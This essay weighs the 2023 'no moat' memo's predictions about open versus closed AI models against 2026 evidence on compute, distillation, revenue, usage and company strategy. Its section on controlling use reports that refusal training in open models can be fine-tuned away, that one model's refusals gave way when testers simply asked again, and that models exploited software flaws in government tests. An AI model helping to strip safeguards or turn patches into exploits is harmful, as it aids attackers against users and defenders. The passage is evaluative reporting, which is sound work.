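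The first prediction has failed so far. Open models came much closer to closed ones than they were in 2023, and some led on individual tests. On its launch day, K3.1 Pro ranked second on another Artificial Analysis index, with 55 to Opus 5.5's 58. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) called that ranking a first for an open model. But by December, Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368 on Raschka's index and K3.1 Pro was at 337. Mostaque's forecast that closed models would stay ahead has been more accurate than Sernau's, although open models nearly caught up in the summer of 2024.

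### How companies built the leading open models

Sernau expected volunteers to close the gap with $100 updates to models of fewer than 20 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Even at 4 bits per weight, the compression used to run LLaMA on a MacBook, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes.

Such models are cheaper to train than their size suggests, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

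6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

This matches Epoch AI's estimate. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens, nearly doubling the total.

At the price Vicuna's developers paid, about $1.56 per processor-hour, training K2.5 would have cost roughly $16 million. Meta spent 135,168 processor-hours training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens, which would have cost about $210,000 at that price. That training took an estimated 7.8 × 10²² operations, and K2.5 needed about 74 times as many. Newer processors would reduce the cost, but the estimate leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs. It is closer to the $10 million that Sernau associated with a large Google model than to the $100 he associated with open models.

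Open developers used little computing by the standards of the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and DeepSeek V3 scored higher on Epoch AI's index with less than a tenth of that. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about a tenth of the computing in Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Sernau was right that huge budgets gave less protection than they seemed to.

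Sernau was also partly right that developers should improve an existing model before starting again. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. On Epoch AI's figures, the May 2025 version of R1 took only about 18% more computing than V3 and scored 7 points higher. But that 18% is 6 × 10²³ operations, nearly eight times the computing used to train the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Moonshot AI likewise made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this involved practice tasks in hundreds of fields and much more computing than K3's own later training. In each case one company made the improvements in a few big steps, whereas Sernau had imagined thousands of small contributions.

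LoRA remained useful for adapting finished models, but replacing full training with low-rank pieces was still an open problem in 2026. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* reported success on a model about 2,800 times smaller than Kimi K3.

Small models improved a great deal. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. That is good news for the hobbyists Sernau admired, but the improvement came with much more initial training. Open developers had tripled training data per active parameter every year since 2022. The second prediction was wrong about both the size of the winning models and how models would be improved.

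### How much came from copying

Open developers could have gained some of this ability cheaply through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Cloutier and colleagues think distillation makes secrets harder to keep, but they describe it as one method among several, since competitors also work out what a leading laboratory did and repeat it. Either method would result in open models arriving months after closed ones. Outsiders can't easily tell which one a developer used, because most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data.

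"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) does not settle whether open models can narrow the gap by imitating closed ones. Broad imitation failed in that study, but it used at most 150 million tokens, about 100,000 times fewer than Moonshot used to train K2. Narrow imitation of factual answers worked. A developer could in principle train a model on a closed model's solutions to programming problems in the same way, then improve it further with reinforcement learning.

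One possible test is to look at subjects on which closed models often refuse to help, because there is less output to copy. Kimi K3 was good at ordinary programming but much weaker at hacking, and *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, in The Decoder, suggested distillation as a reason. Three months later, however, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, up from K3's 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot credits the model's general improvement to reinforcement learning, which suits hacking well because a program can check whether an attack worked. If K3 was weak at hacking because it had too few answers to copy, Moonshot soon overcame that problem.

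In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, as Constantin reports. If the accusation is true, access to computing power explains some of the progress that people attribute to distillation. The evidence supports distillation as a plausible shortcut, but nobody has shown how many months it saved.

### Whether companies could control use

Sernau's fourth prediction was that limits on a closed model achieve nothing, because anyone with an unsanctioned purpose can use an open one. Hacking is the best-measured case. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. For most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10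 months.

Open models may not have kept gaining on closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind closed models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Epoch and AISI used different tests, and closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April. AISI had warned that its result was not a prediction of how soon open models would match that jump.

Tests of Kimi K3 illustrate what the lag means in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The leading closed models used an average of 20 of them to run an attacker's own code, while K3 did so with none. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, K3 averaged 17 steps and the best American models 28.5. But K3 took full control in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards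 did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the test was much easier than breaking into a well-protected company.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI notes that people can often undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. The cheap fine-tuning described in the memo is probably well suited to this, because it only has to change the model's behavior, not teach it anything new. Getting past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals took even less effort, since the testers just asked again.

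Some open developers have tried to limit the danger of their models before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work. Z.ai then published them under a permissive license. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 81% for the version trained without it. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so Sernau was right to the extent that anyone who wanted the missing ability could get about half of it from another open model.

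He was wrong about the newest closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration cannot prevent an open model from reaching the same level later, but the measured lags suggest it gives defenders roughly four to seven months to find and fix flaws first. How much this helps depends on how quickly the fixes reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet shipped them to users.

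## Who paid, and which companies opened their models

In the third quarter of 2026, customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI about $27 billion, almost all of it for closed models. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion for the first time, nearly three times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The sum is approximate because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

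Neither company made an operating profit. Anthropic lost $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing capacity bought on expensive short-term contracts. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so on that measure it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

The best open models were still some months behind, so these sales don't by themselves refute Sernau's third prediction, that people will not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones are comparable in quality. Closed models that did have an equally capable open rival are a better test. Björkegren cites two studies from 2025 which found that open models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed models of equivalent intelligence. If nobody would pay for a closed model when an equivalent open one was available, its price should have collapsed or its customers should have left. The weakness in this evidence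 is the claim of equivalence, since benchmark scores tend to overstate the ability of open models.

### What the usage figures measure

Other evidence favors Sernau much more. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, includes a ranking of models by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. In August 2026, eight of the top ten had open weights. Early that month, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests there, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

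OpenRouter's customers use a service designed for switching between models, so they probably care more about price than most. The ranking leaves out companies that buy directly from Anthropic, ChatGPT's subscribers, and people who run open models on their own computers. Open models are also popular outside OpenRouter. Fireworks, which runs them for paying customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's interface for developers at the end of March, but the figures are five months apart and the market changes quickly.

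Counting tokens also favors wordy models. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens on a set of tests, compared with about 63 million for the median model. A developer who moved a job from a typical model to K3 would roughly double the job's token count without getting any more work done.

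Mozilla's developer survey avoids that problem by counting people. The research firm SlashData questioned 1,494 developers in May 2026 (Carey 2026, *Mozilla Report*). Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. But a hobbyist who tries a model once a month counts as much in a survey as an engineer whose employer spends millions.

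The gap reverses when developers put a model into production, in a working service that other people rely on. 51% had done this with an open model, against 63% with a closed one. Asked about their difficulties, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 24% maintenance, while only 17% said the model was not good enough.

Revenue gives the most lopsided picture. In July, Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of real-world use and 4% of revenue. Those two figures describe different periods. The 4% comes from May to September 2025, when open models had about a fifth of the activity on the platform Mozilla examined, according to Business Standard (2026). With both figures from that period, the revenue for each percentage point of use was:

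Open models: 4 / 20 = 0.2

Closed models: 96 / 80 = 1.2

Closed models therefore brought in six times as much for the same amount of use. This made open models 83% cheaper, which is within the range Björkegren cites. Open models earned little mainly because they were cheap, so their small share of revenue does not mean they had few users. Still, four fifths of the activity went to the more expensive closed models, even on a platform where Sernau's prediction had a good chance of coming true.

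### Why people paid for closed models

A lead of a few months is worth a lot to some customers and nothing to others. Mozilla estimated the lead with data from METR, a research organization that times how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, that length doubled every 5.5 months. Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

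Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, managed tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would manage tasks of about seven hours. A customer with ten-hour jobs had a good reason to pay for the closed model, while one with two-hour jobs could use either. As both kinds of model improve, they manage longer tasks. Closed developers keep the customers with the hardest work, but they have to keep finding customers with harder work.

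The best open models are also less of a bargain than their list prices suggest. Taboga compared the cost of running one set of tests on several models in the summer of 2026:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
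| GLM-5.2 (open) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3's output price was half of Sol's, but running the tests on it cost only 29% less, and it generated text at less than half Sol's speed. Sernau had in mind models that ran on a laptop people already owned. Almost nobody owns the hardware to run K3, so its users have to pay someone for processors even though the weights are free. GLM-5.2 was much cheaper and also fast, but it was a weaker model.

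Customers are paying partly for the software around a model. Cloutier and colleagues attribute their preference for Fable 5 partly to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They add that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 but wasn't better to use, because OpenAI's agent software was cruder at the time. Mozilla reports that changing this software can affect performance more than changing the model. Good software helps explain Anthropic's sales, but it doesn't depend on closed weights, because anyone can write it for an open model.

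Large organizations also want somebody to be responsible when things go wrong. Mozilla says that closed suppliers' default packages include security audits, compliance with American health-privacy rules and a promise not to retain data. Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Apache 2.0, a permissive license common for open models, comes with no support, no schedule of safety updates and no protection against legal claims. Bigger companies can pay to overcome most of the obstacles to using closed models, but Mozilla found that they were barely more likely than small ones to get open models into production. It concluded that the tools and support for open models were still immature.

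Running a model for many people is also difficult. After K3's release, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted one. Ré had expected advantages in resources such as computing capacity to survive.

### Falling prices and two stock-market scares

Selling closed models may not stay lucrative. According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that open models will turn the whole business into a commodity, which they say would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' margins.

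Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, Nolan reports. Revenue still rose by about $5.4 billion, so the cuts lowered its growth by around a tenth, assuming that customers would have used just as much at the old prices. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, but mostly because of the expensive computing contracts. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively, and its adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109%. So far, customers have increased their use faster than prices have fallen, but that could change. Competition among closed developers would push prices down even without open models.

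Investors took fright at open models twice. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview, 27 times as much. DeepSeek also reported spending only $5.6 million on computing to train the base model, against an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Kimi K3, in July 2026, had no such cost advantage. Taboga recorded these price changes around the two releases:

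| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic | no data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |

After R1, investors mainly sold shares in chipmakers, presumably because they thought AI would need fewer chips. But over the next eighteen months, demand for AI chips did not decline, and people used both closed and open models more.

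Investors' reaction to K3 is more relevant to the memo. Z.ai and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers of open models, lost the most value. Alibaba, which also publishes open models but has many other businesses, hardly changed in value. If investors had thought a strong open model would ruin the closed companies, OpenAI and Anthropic should have lost the most.

Taboga warns against attributing these numbers to the releases alone. Both periods overlapped with earnings season, and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the US and Iran and a wider fall in chip stocks. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed, so their figures come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Still, a 35% fall in three days is hard to attribute to general market nervousness when the S&P 500 lost 1.5%.

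Taboga himself thinks open models move profits around the industry more than they destroy them. He compares them with the open-source software of the 1990s, which made one layer of computing free and shifted profits toward companies that sold infrastructure, support and integration. On this view, companies that have only a model to sell are most at risk.

### Meta's return to open weights

The memo's fifth prediction was that whoever owns the open ecosystem wins, and Sernau expected the winner to be Meta. Meta soon took on that role, releasing Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 with weights that anyone could download. By 2024 it had announced nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B came close to the best closed models.

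Meta then lost its lead. Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, and developers moved to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Meta did not release a Llama 5. It reorganized its AI work into a new laboratory, which released its first model, Muse Spark, with closed weights in April 2026.

On 5 August Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, also closed. Five days later it published Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Hugging Face welcomed the company back in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Mozilla wrote in its September report that a "major US lab" had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks, almost certainly referring to Meta.

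Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The license has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though evidently not all, use the model for free.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Llama gave Meta influence over other developers while its rivals took more of the revenue. Sernau was right that Meta could use outsiders' improvements, but so could everyone else. Most of those improvements adapted existing models, but in 2025 Meta needed a better base model. The developers building on Llama did not supply one, and they had little reason to stay once other companies offered better base models.

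Publishing weights also deprived Meta of information. Patience notes that a downloaded model sends back no record of what people ask it or where it fails. Meta values such records enough to offer developers a steep discount on its paid interface if they let Meta train on their requests. Sernau had expected the open ecosystem to understand users best, but much of what it learned never reached the company that published the model.

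Open weights may still suit Meta better than its rivals. It earns its money from advertising, so it gives up little revenue by publishing a model, and it pays nothing for the requests that people run on their own machines. Patience sees the new releases as a way for Meta to reach computers and devices it does not control. Sernau's comparison with Android is weaker than it looked in 2023, because Google owns an operating system on which it can install its own services, and Meta does not. Open weights also bring in no money directly, and Meta's free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was 91% lower than a year earlier.

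### Google and OpenAI open their smaller models

Google came closest to following the memo's advice. In February 2024 it released Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, but kept its main Gemini models closed. Gemma is respectable among small models. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it compared the model with two others, one of which was a 31-billion-parameter Gemma.

There is little sign that Gemma gave Google the kind of power that Android did. Google puts a small version of Gemini on Android phones and supplies a model for Apple's AI features, and neither arrangement depends on open weights. Patience thinks Google is less exposed to Muse Glimmer than Microsoft is, citing both Gemma and Google's control of Android. Gemma therefore looks like a useful defense that did not require Google to give away its best models.

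OpenAI waited longer, until August 2025, to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Taboga says American laboratories released open models partly in response to DeepSeek R1. Releasing gpt-oss was at most a small step toward the openness Sernau had urged, because OpenAI's strongest models stayed closed. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's growth in 2026 to competitive new models, price cuts and agents that automate work.

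Neither Google nor OpenAI dominated open models. Eight of the models in OpenRouter's top ten in August 2026 were open, and Chinese developers made seven of them.

### The Chinese laboratories

By Sernau's reasoning, these Chinese developers should have won. They had the most popular open models, and Mozilla found that 89% of developers in China and East Asia used open models, a higher share than anywhere else. But no single company owned this ecosystem for long, because developers who can switch models easily are no more loyal to an open model than to a closed one. According to the investor Tunguz, DeepSeek had an early lead on OpenRouter, MiniMax and Moonshot overtook it in late 2025 and early 2026, and newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek then changed the order again.

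Publishing weights also limits what a developer can charge. Any company with enough processors can offer the same model, so the price cannot stay far above the cost of running it. Moonshot briefly avoided this limit by selling access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, the first rise in an open model's list price that Mozilla had recorded. Such an increase can last only if other hosts can't profitably charge less, which suggests that DeepSeek's earlier prices were very low.

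Hosting companies and services such as OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August, can profit from a popular open model without paying to train it. The laboratories that trained the models gained attention and customers. After K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 40 times as much.
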